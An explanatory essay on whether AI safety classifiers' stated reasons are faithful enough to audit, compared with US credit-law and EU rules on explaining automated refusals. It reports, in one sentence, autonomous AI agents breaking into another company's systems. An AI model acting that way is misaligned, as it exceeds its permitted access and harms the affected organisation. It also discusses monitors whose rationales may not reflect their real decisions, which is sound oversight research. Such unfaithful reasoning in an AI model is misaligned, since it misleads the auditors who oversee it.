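# Whether learned safety classifiers can give reasons faithful enough to audit

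## What an auditor needs from a stated reason

A safety classifier is a trained model that checks whether a piece of text, or an action by an AI system, breaks a safety policy. Engineers also call it a guardrail, a guard model or a safety monitor. Its output, the verdict, is usually one of two labels, such as safe or unsafe, and the software around it then allows or blocks the text. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an article by a firm that tests AI models, describes two places to use such a classifier with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The classifier can screen the input (the user's request) before the main model receives it, or the output (the model's reply) before the user sees it. Some products screen both and some only one.

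*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) points out that a reviewer or auditor may need to know why a request was blocked to check that the block complies with company policy or the law. Similarly, US credit law has long required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. But a safety classifier can output a convincing reason that had no part in its verdict. Whether an auditor can use the stated reasons to audit the classifier depends on how often this happens and whether the auditor can detect it.

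### How a classifier learns a policy

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, used 127,465 conversations for training, each labelled for whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the main model had refused. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numerical parameters, until the correct labels receive high probability. The written policy affects this kind of classifier only through the labels, because the training data contains the results of applying the rule a labeller had in mind but not the rule itself.

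Other developers start from the policy text. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier for user requests, writes a policy with 46 sections and 2,940 subcategories and generates synthetic training examples for each part. For every harmful subcategory, it adds harmless requests with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent, because a classifier trained without them tends to learn keywords and then blocks a journalist or a crime victim who uses the same words as a criminal. Other classifiers take the policy as part of their input, so the operator (the party that runs the classifier) can change a clause without retraining. In all of these designs, the weights compute the verdict, and the policy document only describes what they should do.

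Developers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that break the policy) and recall (the share of policy-breaking items that it flags). F1 measures only the classifier's verdicts, so a high score is no evidence about its reasons.

### A blocked request for a home address

Suppose clause 4 of an operator's policy, the privacy clause, forbids helping anyone get the home address of an identifiable private person. A user types: "Find the home address of Dana Whitlock, the dental nurse at the Mill Road clinic." The classifier blocks the request.

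The case is invented but ordinary. Artificial Analysis wrote a test policy for several classifiers that lists a request for someone's home address as an example of a violation. Chatbots may also refuse such requests themselves. When a writer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked Google's Gemini for a person's home address, it declined on privacy grounds, but within two questions the writer had instructions for locating someone.

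Most classifiers would return the label and no explanation, as *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) observes. Those that offer more use one of three forms:

- Highlighted words. The classifier marks the parts of the request that supposedly count, here perhaps "home address" and "Dana Whitlock". The classifier that Islam and Surdeanu built works this way.
- A rationale written with the verdict. The model generates some sentences of analysis and a verdict in one response. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that outputs an analysis together with the identifiers of the rules it finds violated.
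- An explanation written afterwards. The verdict comes first, and a further step produces text to go with it. *RealGuard* (2026) offers short explanations of this sort to human reviewers, with a warning from its developers that they may mislead.

The operator's system might return the text "The user asks for the home address of a named private individual, which clause 4 forbids." This is a rule-level justification because it names the clause and the facts in the request that meet the clause's conditions. An auditor could ask for little more from the form of a reason.

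### Four questions about one sentence

Is the reason plausible? Most readers would find it convincing. It is short and specific, and it fits the request.

A stated reason should apply the policy correctly. The reason here does, because clause 4 covers home addresses and Whitlock is identifiable and, as far as the request shows, a private person. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, call this property policy grounding, and they mark a rationale down if it is generic, cites an irrelevant rule or fails to connect the rule to the input. The rule's exact wording matters. In an example from *AdaGuard*, an AI agent tries a forbidden operation and fails, which breaks a rule against attempting the operation but not one against completing it. A correct verdict does not guarantee a correct reading of the policy. *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (2026), a study of classifiers that handle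 images as well as text, found that some models reached the right verdict but attributed the harm to the wrong target or category.

An auditor needs the verdict to follow from the stated reason. If the reason is that clause 4 forbids the request, the verdict should be to block it. Wang and colleagues call this decision entailment and show that it can fail in both directions. Some rationales identify a harmful request but end in a safe verdict, and others describe a harmless request but end in an unsafe one.

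An auditor cannot tell from the stated reason alone whether it produced the verdict. Suppose the training data contained very few harmless requests with the phrase "home address", and the classifier learned to block any request containing it. Then the phrase caused the block, and the fact that Whitlock is a private person played no part. The stated reason would still be convincing, right about clause 4 and sufficient to justify a block, but it would be false as an account of what happened inside the classifier.

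The same fault would make the classifier block "How do I change my home address with the tax office?", which clause 4 permits. It might well also make the classifier allow "Which house does Dana Whitlock from the Mill Road clinic go back to after work?", which clause 4 forbids. An auditor who read only the Whitlock record would not expect either mistake.

A model can write a sound reason and decide on some other basis, because one training process can teach the two skills separately. Wang and colleagues warn that a model may learn to write plausible rationales while its decisions depend on partly separate internal representations. There is some evidence that this happens. When Na had a classifier write a new rationale, the verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. This result does not prove that the decisions are separate from the rationales, since the verdict would also stay the same if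 the classifier identified the same real violation in each new rationale.

A reason can also be faithful but unconvincing. "Blocked because the request contains the words 'home address'" misreads clause 4 and would persuade nobody. But it would correctly state why the classifier blocked the request, which is what the auditor most needs to know.

### What "faithful" means

The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), an opinion paper on how to evaluate explanations of language models. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. In one of their examples, a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations can be plausible with no guarantee of being faithful, because it learns what a good explanation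 looks like regardless of what the model did. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

A panel of expert readers therefore cannot certify faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched it would not need the explanation. Comparing the explanation with reasons that humans have marked as correct also fails, because it tests for what the model should have done rather than what it did. For the Whitlock request, a lawyer's approval of the sentence about clause 4 is good evidence that the sentence is a correct reading of the policy, but it is no evidence that this reading led the classifier to block the request.

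There remains a more philosophical difficulty: what is the "reasoning process" of a model, and how could anyone compare it with a sentence? Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed answer. They found a collection of tests, which they traced to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that gives different reasons for two models with identical verdicts is therefore unfaithful.
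- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It would count against a method if it explained the block on Whitlock's address by the privacy clause and a block on her brother's address by a clause on harassment.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. This supports the deletion test, in which the tester removes the words that a reason cites and measures how far the classifier's confidence falls.

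The paper states these assumptions without claiming that they hold, and the home-address case shows why. A classifier that had learned clause 4 and one that had learned the phrase "home address" would agree on every request in which the phrase and a private person occur together. An auditor who tested only such requests would conclude that the two classifiers made decisions in the same way. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because "home" and "address" matter to the privacy clause mainly in combination.

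Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model's computation, so it loses information and will depart from what the model does on some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for a graded measure of when a method is "sufficiently faithful" for practical use, though they leave open how to measure the grade. It could vary by model, task, or region of the input space. A classifier's reasons might be dependable for privacy verdicts but poor for fraud verdicts, or dependable for short direct requests but poor for long role-play.

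### Who audits, and with what access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that an organisation's claims are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. Here, the claim is that a classifier applies its policy properly. The auditor may be a regulator, a contracted firm, an outside researcher or the operator's own staff. Brundage and colleagues do not consider an internal team independent enough to give credible assurance on its own.

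In a survey of roles, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that internal teams usually have full access to the model, regulators and trusted third parties have partial or full access, and outside researchers see only its behaviour. But role alone does not determine access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) notes that a company which deploys another firm's model may have the logs but not the weights. An operator that uses a bought-in classifier can be in the same position with its own system.

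Writers on auditing commonly distinguish black-box access from white-box access to weights and intermediate computations. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a system and observe its outputs. For stated reasons, it helps to divide black-box access further by whether the auditor can choose the inputs, because this matters greatly.

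An auditor who sees only a classifier's outputs has a file of past requests, verdicts and reasons. The auditor can check these against the policy to judge whether each reason is plausible, whether it reflects a correct reading of the policy clause it cites, and whether the verdict follows. The file offers at most hints about whether the reasons are faithful, such as two nearly identical requests with opposite verdicts.

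An auditor who can run new inputs can send the question about the tax office and see how the classifier responds. Outside researchers already run their own inputs. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), researchers repeatedly sent the same 3,121 texts to moderation systems from OpenAI and DeepSeek and detected changes that the companies had not announced. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on sentences a group of simpler filters had all passed, 33.9% of the unsafe verdicts from Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, fell under privacy. Such a count doesn't explain why the classifier chose that category, but an auditor can use it to decide which inputs to vary first.

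An auditor who has the weights can also examine the intermediate computations, look for a signal that tracks whether the person is private, and alter it to see whether the verdict changes. How much this adds depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what information each had. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to internals in estimating the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Access to internals was decisive in detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as its real response. Neither task involved stated reasons, but checking whether a reason is the real one seems closer to detecting a substituted response than to estimating an average, which suggests that auditors without access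 to internals will find it hard.

Auditors may be unable to query the model they are investigating. Goyal and colleagues recount that after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their seven questions were agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

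### Faithful enough for what

The least demanding use of a reason is to correct one case. Suppose a classifier blocks a user's question about the tax office, the user appeals, and a reviewer wants to know what went wrong. The reason need only be right about this input, in the practical sense that the verdict should change if the fact it cites changes. If the stated reason is that the user sought a private individual's address, the user might rewrite the question to make clear that the address is their own. If the classifier blocks it again because it was reacting to a phrase that is still in the question, the reason was not faithful enough even for an appeal. An auditor who can run new inputs can check this with a few variants of the request.

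An auditor looking for a misapplied clause reads many reasons together, so whether the errors lean the same way matters more than how many there are. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 blocks under clause 4 came from the phrase alone. If the reasons misreport the cause at random one time in ten, the auditor will count about 340 blocks as caused by the phrase (270 correctly and 70 by mistake), and will find the fault but slightly overestimate it. If the system instead writes the same sound sentence about clause 4 every time, it will be right about 700 blocks, but the auditor will count none as caused by the phrase and will miss the fault.

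Na argues that a readable rationale gives an operator something to audit even when it does not affect the verdict. Such a rationale exposes the operator's reading of the policy to audit, but not how the classifier applies the clause.

Certification requires the most from stated reasons, because a certificate covers requests that nobody has sent yet. An auditor could ignore the reasons and certify only the verdicts, using a large test set. If the certificate relies on the reasons, the auditor needs to measure how often they are unfaithful, with a bound on the error. If 300 reasons drawn at random all pass a reliable test, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1%. This bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, not to those of a user who searches for exceptions. It also doesn't carry over when the system changes materially. Brundage and colleagues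 propose that a certificate should name the model version and safety configuration it rests on, and lapse when these change materially. At the lowest of their four levels of assurance, auditors take a company's representations largely at face value, and an auditor who relies on reasons that nobody has tested for faithfulness is doing the same.

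## The standard that credit law sets: specific, accurate and principal reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit has to tell that person why. This duty comes from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Congress passed the Act in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 extended it to other grounds, such as race, religion and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency with primary responsibility for the Act since 2011, gives this history in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

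The duty applies to any adverse action, which includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms or declining to raise a credit limit. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and it may either give its reasons or explain how to get them.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a statement of reasons to be specific and indicate the principal reasons (12 CFR 1002.9(b)(2)). The Official Interpretations, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, explain how to apply this requirement. The CFPB later addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023).

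### What the reasons are for

The 2022 circular collects the purposes that judges and legislators have given for the duty. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court named two goals, consumer protection and education. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), another appeals court explained that the duty protects consumers because lenders who know they must explain their decisions will be less inclined to discriminate. The Senate report on the 1976 amendments adds that applicants who learn the reason can try to improve their credit standing, and can have the mistake corrected if the lender relied on wrong or inadequate information.

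None of this works if the reasons are inaccurate. If a lender could cite any respectable reason, having to explain a refusal would do little to deter it from refusing for an improper one. Suppose an applicant's file wrongly shows a bankruptcy, and the lender refuses the loan because of it but cites the applicant's short time at their address. The applicant has no cause to look for the error and may needlessly put off moving house.

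Congress designed the notice for applicants, however, and each applicant sees only one decision. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats applicants properly in general needs many notices and a way to check them against the model.

### The duty as a checklist

A person with a refusal notice and the lender's records could check the notice by asking six questions.

1. Does the notice name a factor? It is not enough to cite the lender's internal standards or policies, or to tell applicants that they failed to achieve a qualifying score. Nor can the lender call the application incomplete if it had enough information to make a credit decision and made one.
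2. Did the decision depend on that factor? The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". For a scoring system, this means only factors that the system scored. For a human decision, it means factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed.
3. Are all the principal factors there? The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Regulation B sets no number, though the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and it accepts several methods of selecting them. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggered an automatic refusal, the notice must name it.
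4. Is the wording as narrow as the factor? A lender that considers only references from banks and other depository institutions should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".
5. If the lender used a standard form, do the ticked items match the real factors? The CFPB publishes sample forms with a list of common reasons. A lender that ticks the closest item does not comply if that item was not the factor it used. It has to change the form, or tick "other" and write in the real reason.
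6. Do the reasons come from the stage at which the applicant failed? Some lenders score an application first and then have an employee review it. If the applicant passes the scoring and the employee refuses, the reasons must be factors that the employee reviewed, even if the scoring system also used them. If the score falls in a grey band and the employee then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages.

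The checklist has no question about how or why a factor counted, because a lender need not explain this. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without writing "too short a period of residence". A lender must disclose a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The Official Interpretations give "age of automobile" as an example.

The 2023 circular gives the example of a complex model that refuses an application because of the applicant's profession. "Failed to achieve a qualifying score" would fail the first question. The CFPB considers that "Insufficient projected income", though much more convincing, would probably breach the duty too, because the model used the profession and not an income projection. The lender may sincerely believe that profession matters because it affects future income, but it still has to name the profession,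 even if that looks odd or unfair to the applicant.

In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, credit law requires reasons to be faithful but does not require them to be plausible. If the phrase "home address" caused the block on the Whitlock request, a reason that named the phrase would meet that standard, but the sentence about clause 4 would not.

A lender can meet the standard without describing the rule its model applied, so the notice may not show whether a factor counted for or against people like the applicant, or whether it mattered only in combination with another factor. A list of factors therefore provides less than a rule-level justification, which also has to connect the facts to a clause.

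### Why a credit score's "key factors" are not enough

A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), requires a similar-looking list. It applies when someone takes adverse action based wholly or partly on a consumer report, a file that a credit bureau or similar company compiles about a person. If the decision also used a credit score, the person must receive the score and its "key factors", which the FCRA defines as all the relevant elements or reasons that adversely affected the score, in order of importance. The list generally has at most four factors, with a fifth allowed if one of them is the number of inquiries about the person's credit.

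ECOA requires a lender to give the reasons for its decision, whereas key factors explain only the applicant's credit score. Suppose a lender obtains a score that high card balances have lowered, but refuses the loan mainly because the applicant started a new job last month. The key factors will correctly list the card balances, but the principal reason for the refusal is the new job, which may not have affected the score. The Official Interpretations therefore state that a lender does not satisfy the ECOA duty by disclosing the key factors, or by telling the applicant that it obtained and used a credit report.

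ECOA applies to creditors, whereas the FCRA's notice rules apply to anyone who acts on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

### Opaque models

Regulation B was written when lenders used judgment or simple scoring systems, and someone could look up which factors had counted. A lender that uses a large machine-learning model may not know this. The 2022 circular considers whether such a lender must still give specific reasons.

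The CFPB answered that the duty applies equally to all credit decisions, whatever technology the lender uses, and that a lender cannot excuse a breach by saying its model is too complicated or opaque to understand. Under the circular, ECOA and Regulation B do not permit a lender to use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot provide specific and accurate reasons. This holds even if the algorithm predicts defaults more accurately than one the lender could explain.

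The circular's first footnote addresses the use of post-hoc explanations for opaque models, which a separate method computes after the decision. Such explanations "approximate models", and a lender must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models".

The footnote raises the central difficulty for safety classifiers too. Validating an approximation requires comparing it with the truth. A scorecard adds up points for each factor, and those points determine the decision, so the real reasons are known. An opaque model has no independent record of its real reasons, so the lender can only test an explanation indirectly, for instance by changing a factor it cites and rerunning the model. Regulation B requires accurate reasons, but the CFPB, like Jacovi and Goldberg, did not say how close an approximation must be, and it specified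 no test or tolerable error rate.

The 2023 circular applies the same standard to information that some models use but credit files do not normally contain, such as where a person shops. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason. The lender would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. An applicant could hardly guess a factor whose link to credit is not intuitive, and the lender has no duty to explain the link. The circular points out that naming the exact factor may therefore matter more in such cases.

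### The US position in December 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but it left the duty to give reasons alone. The final rule, which it issued on 22 April and which took effect on 21 July, makes three changes:

- It removes liability for disparate impact, which arises when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.
- It narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying.
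- It restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which for-profit lenders offer credit to disadvantaged groups.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, strongly opposes the rule, but its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the section on adverse action notices among the parts that "remain untouched". In August, after the rule took effect, the Official Interpretations still contained the comments on which the checklist is based. KPMG (2026) describes a second final rule, which narrows the collection of data on small-business lending.

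The first change does affect what people can do with a reason once they have it. Under the old regulation, if many refusal notices cited a factor that mostly excluded one ethnic group, that pattern could support a claim even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The amended interpretations, which NCLC quotes, cover neutral criteria only where they function as proxies for protected characteristics and someone designed or applied them intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis. The notice must still name the factor, but this is now less useful as evidence under ECOA, at least on the CFPB's reading of the Act.

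The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in the District of Columbia to overturn the rule. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed another suit in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. That suit challenges the same three changes, so the duty to give reasons would remain whichever side won.

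The status of the two circulars is less certain. The CFPB's website still carried the 2022 circular in July 2026 with no notice of withdrawal, which suggests but does not prove that it stands. According to the 2023 circular, circulars are general statements of policy and impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The binding requirements are in the Act and Regulation B, and the comment about factors "actually considered or scored" is in the Official Interpretations. None of these makes an exception for complex models. If the CFPB withdrew both circulars, lenders would have the same duty, though they would lose a clear warning about how the agency reads the law and might expect weaker enforcement.

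Bank supervisors have recently added little to that duty. On 4 November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners named after the current administration's term for artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework covers credit decisions but does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objects that it ignores the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) also reports that the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with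 AI, and independent audits of lending models. The law already provides most of that guarantee, but the audits would be new and would let someone other than the applicant check whether the explanations are true.

The Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending practices, as PYMNTS reported in *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The warning concerns which factors lenders use, not how they explain them. An accurate notice helps here only by showing that the lender used such a record.

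Colorado set out to extend the duty beyond credit with its 2024 law on high-risk AI, which as first passed also covered decisions about employment, housing, insurance and several other matters. It required the organisation using the AI system to disclose the principal reasons for an adverse decision, including how and to what degree the system contributed. Legislators have since amended the law, so these requirements may have changed.

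### The European Court's version

European law sets a similar standard through the right of access in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This right covers people's data about themselves and, for certain automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted that phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-reference company, had found that the customer was not creditworthy enough. The customer asked the company how it had reached that result, and the dispute over its answer went through the Austrian authorities and courts before a Vienna court referred it to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

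The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the customer's data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not use either to understand or contest the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result.

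Like "actually considered or scored" in the American interpretations, "actually applied" rules out a convincing account of some other process. The European duty is stricter in one respect. A US lender can list "length of residence" without explaining how it used that factor, but the Austrian company has to give some idea of how it used the data. However, the European explanation comes in response to a request for access, while a US lender must either send its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

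An explanation of how changes in the data would have altered the result, as the Court suggested, is also easier to check than a list of factors. If a company tells a customer that two more years at the same address would have produced a pass, anyone who can run the model can test this by adding the two years. Naming "length of residence" alone gives them no such prediction to test, since it could be a principal reason even if no realistic change in it would have reversed the refusal. A statement about what would have changed the result is still only a partial account of the model, because it can be correct about one change without showing what others would do.

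Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy, but the Court did not accept that a trade secret automatically defeats the right to an explanation. A company that claims one must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. That authority or court can see material that the customer cannot, so it is better able to judge whether the explanation given to the customer is true.

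## How lenders compute the reasons, and where the computation fails

A lender that uses a scorecard refuses applicants whose total points fall below a cutoff, and it knows exactly how many points each factor contributed. A refused applicant has usually lost points on most factors, but a refusal notice names only a few, so the lender needs a rule for choosing which to name.

### One applicant, two accurate lists

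The Official Interpretations of Regulation B give two examples of such a rule (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). A lender may name the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the cutoff, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

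Suppose a scorecard has four factors and a cutoff of 100. An applicant gets 40 points for payment record, 15 for balances, 20 for the age of their oldest account and 10 for recent credit applications. The total is 85, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Applicant | Average near cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 40 | 45 | 5 | 55 | 15 |
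| Balances | 15 | 22 | 7 | 24 | 9 |
| Age of oldest account | 20 | 23 | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Recent applications | 10 | 12 | 2 | 13 | 3 |
| Total | 85 | 102 | 17 | 122 | 37 |

If the notice has room for two reasons, comparing the applicant with the near-cutoff average gives balances first and payment record second. Comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants gives payment record first and account age second, so the notice omits balances.

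Both lists are accurate, since the scorecard scored every factor and the subtraction is right. They differ because the average applicant has a much better payment record and a much older account than someone who barely passes, but only slightly better balances. The "principal reason" therefore depends on whom the applicant is compared with, as well as on the model and the applicant. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so the notice usually won't show which comparison the lender used, and an auditor has to ask.

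A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results, as Blattner and Spiess (2023) note in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a study for the research organisation FinRegLab. This is a strange test, because the two methods in the Official Interpretations can themselves disagree. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a comparison close to the cutoff, because the notice explains why the lender refused an applicant rather than approving them, and the applicant needs to know where they fell short. By that argument, the notice to our applicant should cite the balances.

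### Sharing out a joint effect

On a scorecard, an applicant's balances earn 15 points regardless of the applicant's payment record. In a machine-learning model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so no factor has a fixed number of points. The lender then needs a way to divide the joint effects among the factors.

Many lenders' tools use the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a cooperative game among its players. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way for lenders to explain refusals with it. The lender first picks a baseline, the record of an applicant it would approve. It then switches the factors one at a time from the baseline's values to the refused applicant's and notes how much the model's score changes at each switch. A factor's effect may depend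 on which others have already been switched, so the lender averages it over every possible order.

In symbols, let n be the number of factors. Let v(S) be the score of a record that has the applicant's values for the factors in the set S and the baseline's values for the rest. The Shapley value of factor k is

φ(k) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k. The second is the change in score when k switches. The values for all the factors add up to the whole difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

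For the scorecard, the baseline is a record that earns the near-cutoff average on every factor. Switching balances lowers the points for that factor from 22 to 15, so the total falls by 7 whichever other factors have already switched. The second bracket is therefore −7 for every S. The weights in the first bracket add up to 1, so the Shapley value of balances is −7. The other factors come to −5, −3 and −2, and the four values add up to −17, the gap between 85 and 102. For any additive model, a factor's Shapley value is its shortfall from the baseline, so Shapley values extend the method in the Official Interpretations to models that are not additive.

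The extension creates a new problem when two features affect the score only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a model predicts the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will fail to repay), so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high utilization (heavy use of the available credit limit) together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, independently. The method assigns the whole 4 to whichever of history and utilization it switches later, so on average each gets 2. A notice with two reasons will therefore name late payments and inquiries and leave out both history and utilization.

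Yet correcting the utilization alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. Congress wanted notices to help people find errors in their credit reports, but if the credit bureau had misreported the utilization, this notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix this case but fail in others. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. An applicant with both gains nothing by correcting one, so this ranking would assign neither factor a share of the penalty, while the Shapley value would assign half to each. The Official Interpretations forbid lenders to leave out a principal reason but do not explain how to rank factors that act together, so they do not settle which method is right.

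### Correlated factors and the choice of baseline

Switching factors one at a time can also produce records that no applicant could have. Utilization is the balance divided by the limit, so a record with one person's utilization and another's balance and limit is impossible, and the model's score for it means little. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) therefore switches all three as one block. This keeps the arithmetic consistent, but the lender can't tell from a large value for the block whether to write "high utilization", "high balance" or "low limit", and the law requires the wording to be as specific as the factor.

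Another remedy is to fill in the factors not yet switched with values typical of people who resemble the applicant on the switched factors. This avoids most impossible records, but it can attribute part of the score to a factor that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses balances but not the number of store cards, and people with many store cards tend to have high balances. Learning that an applicant has many store cards then worsens the expected score, so the method attributes part of the poor score to store cards. A notice that named store cards would break the rule that reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even though the calculation contained no error.

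Correlated variables can also hide a reason by splitting its effect among them. Blattner and Spiess point out that a traditional model may have one variable for late mortgage payments, while a machine-learning model has separate variables for payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If late mortgage payments lower an applicant's score by 6 points and the three variables share the loss equally, each accounts for 2 points. An unrelated factor that lowers the score by 2.5 points will rank above all three. Lenders can reduce this problem by adding up the values for related variables before ranking, but the reasons then also depend on how lenders choose to group the variables.

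The choice of baseline matters at least as much as it did for the scorecard. Nair and colleagues report that lenders commonly use a record with the best or nearly the best values on every factor, though they think a percentile such as the median may be more reasonable. They also consider using the point on the approval boundary closest to the refused applicant. This shows the smallest changes needed for approval, but it gives each applicant a different baseline.

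Even with a baseline near the cutoff, the main reason for a refusal can depend on which applicants are chosen for comparison. Sudjianto and Burakov trained a model on simulated credit files, then compared refused applicants with others who had only just passed. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of their available credit. When the researchers compared this applicant with a broad sample of people who had just passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores. They then used the same model to compare the applicant with people who had just passed but had more similar delinquency histories. This second group used 27% of their available credit on average, and card borrowing became the largest contribution.

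Both comparisons arguably satisfy the near-cutoff method, and the Shapley values add up exactly in each. Sudjianto and Burakov caution that an exact sum shows only that the values account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate. An auditor who confirms that the values add up still has to ask why the lender chose those people for the comparison.

### A test of the tools that lenders can buy

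Blattner and Spiess ran the most thorough public test of these methods on credit models. They trained models on US credit-bureau records from 2009 to 2017 and selected 3,000 credit-card applicants whose chance of default one model put above 10%, the threshold for refusal. Five companies that sell explanation tools then named the four factors that most drove each refusal, and the researchers also tested four versions of open-source tools.

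Six of the nine tools used SHAP, a family of methods and software that estimates Shapley values. The other three used LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record and runs each through the model. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation. Nair and colleagues argue that LIME is poorly suited to explaining credit refusals when the refused applicant's record is far from the approved applicant's, because a linear model fitted around one record may be a poor approximation near the other.

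Nobody knows the true reasons for a complex model's refusals, so Blattner and Spiess tested the named factors in two indirect ways. They looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four factors and checked whether the model accepted that person. If it did, something other than the four factors must have mattered. They also changed the four factors in the applicant's favour and checked whether the model now approved the application. These are the average results for the two complex models, a neural network and a model that combines many decision trees (XGBoost), each using hundreds of variables:

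| How the tool chose four factors | Similar applicants whom the model accepted | Refusals that became approvals |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest contributions towards refusal | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance, but it did much better on a simple logistic regression, where the model accepted only 18% of similar applicants, compared with 27% for random factors. LIME fits a straight line, so it probably works best where the model is already close to linear.

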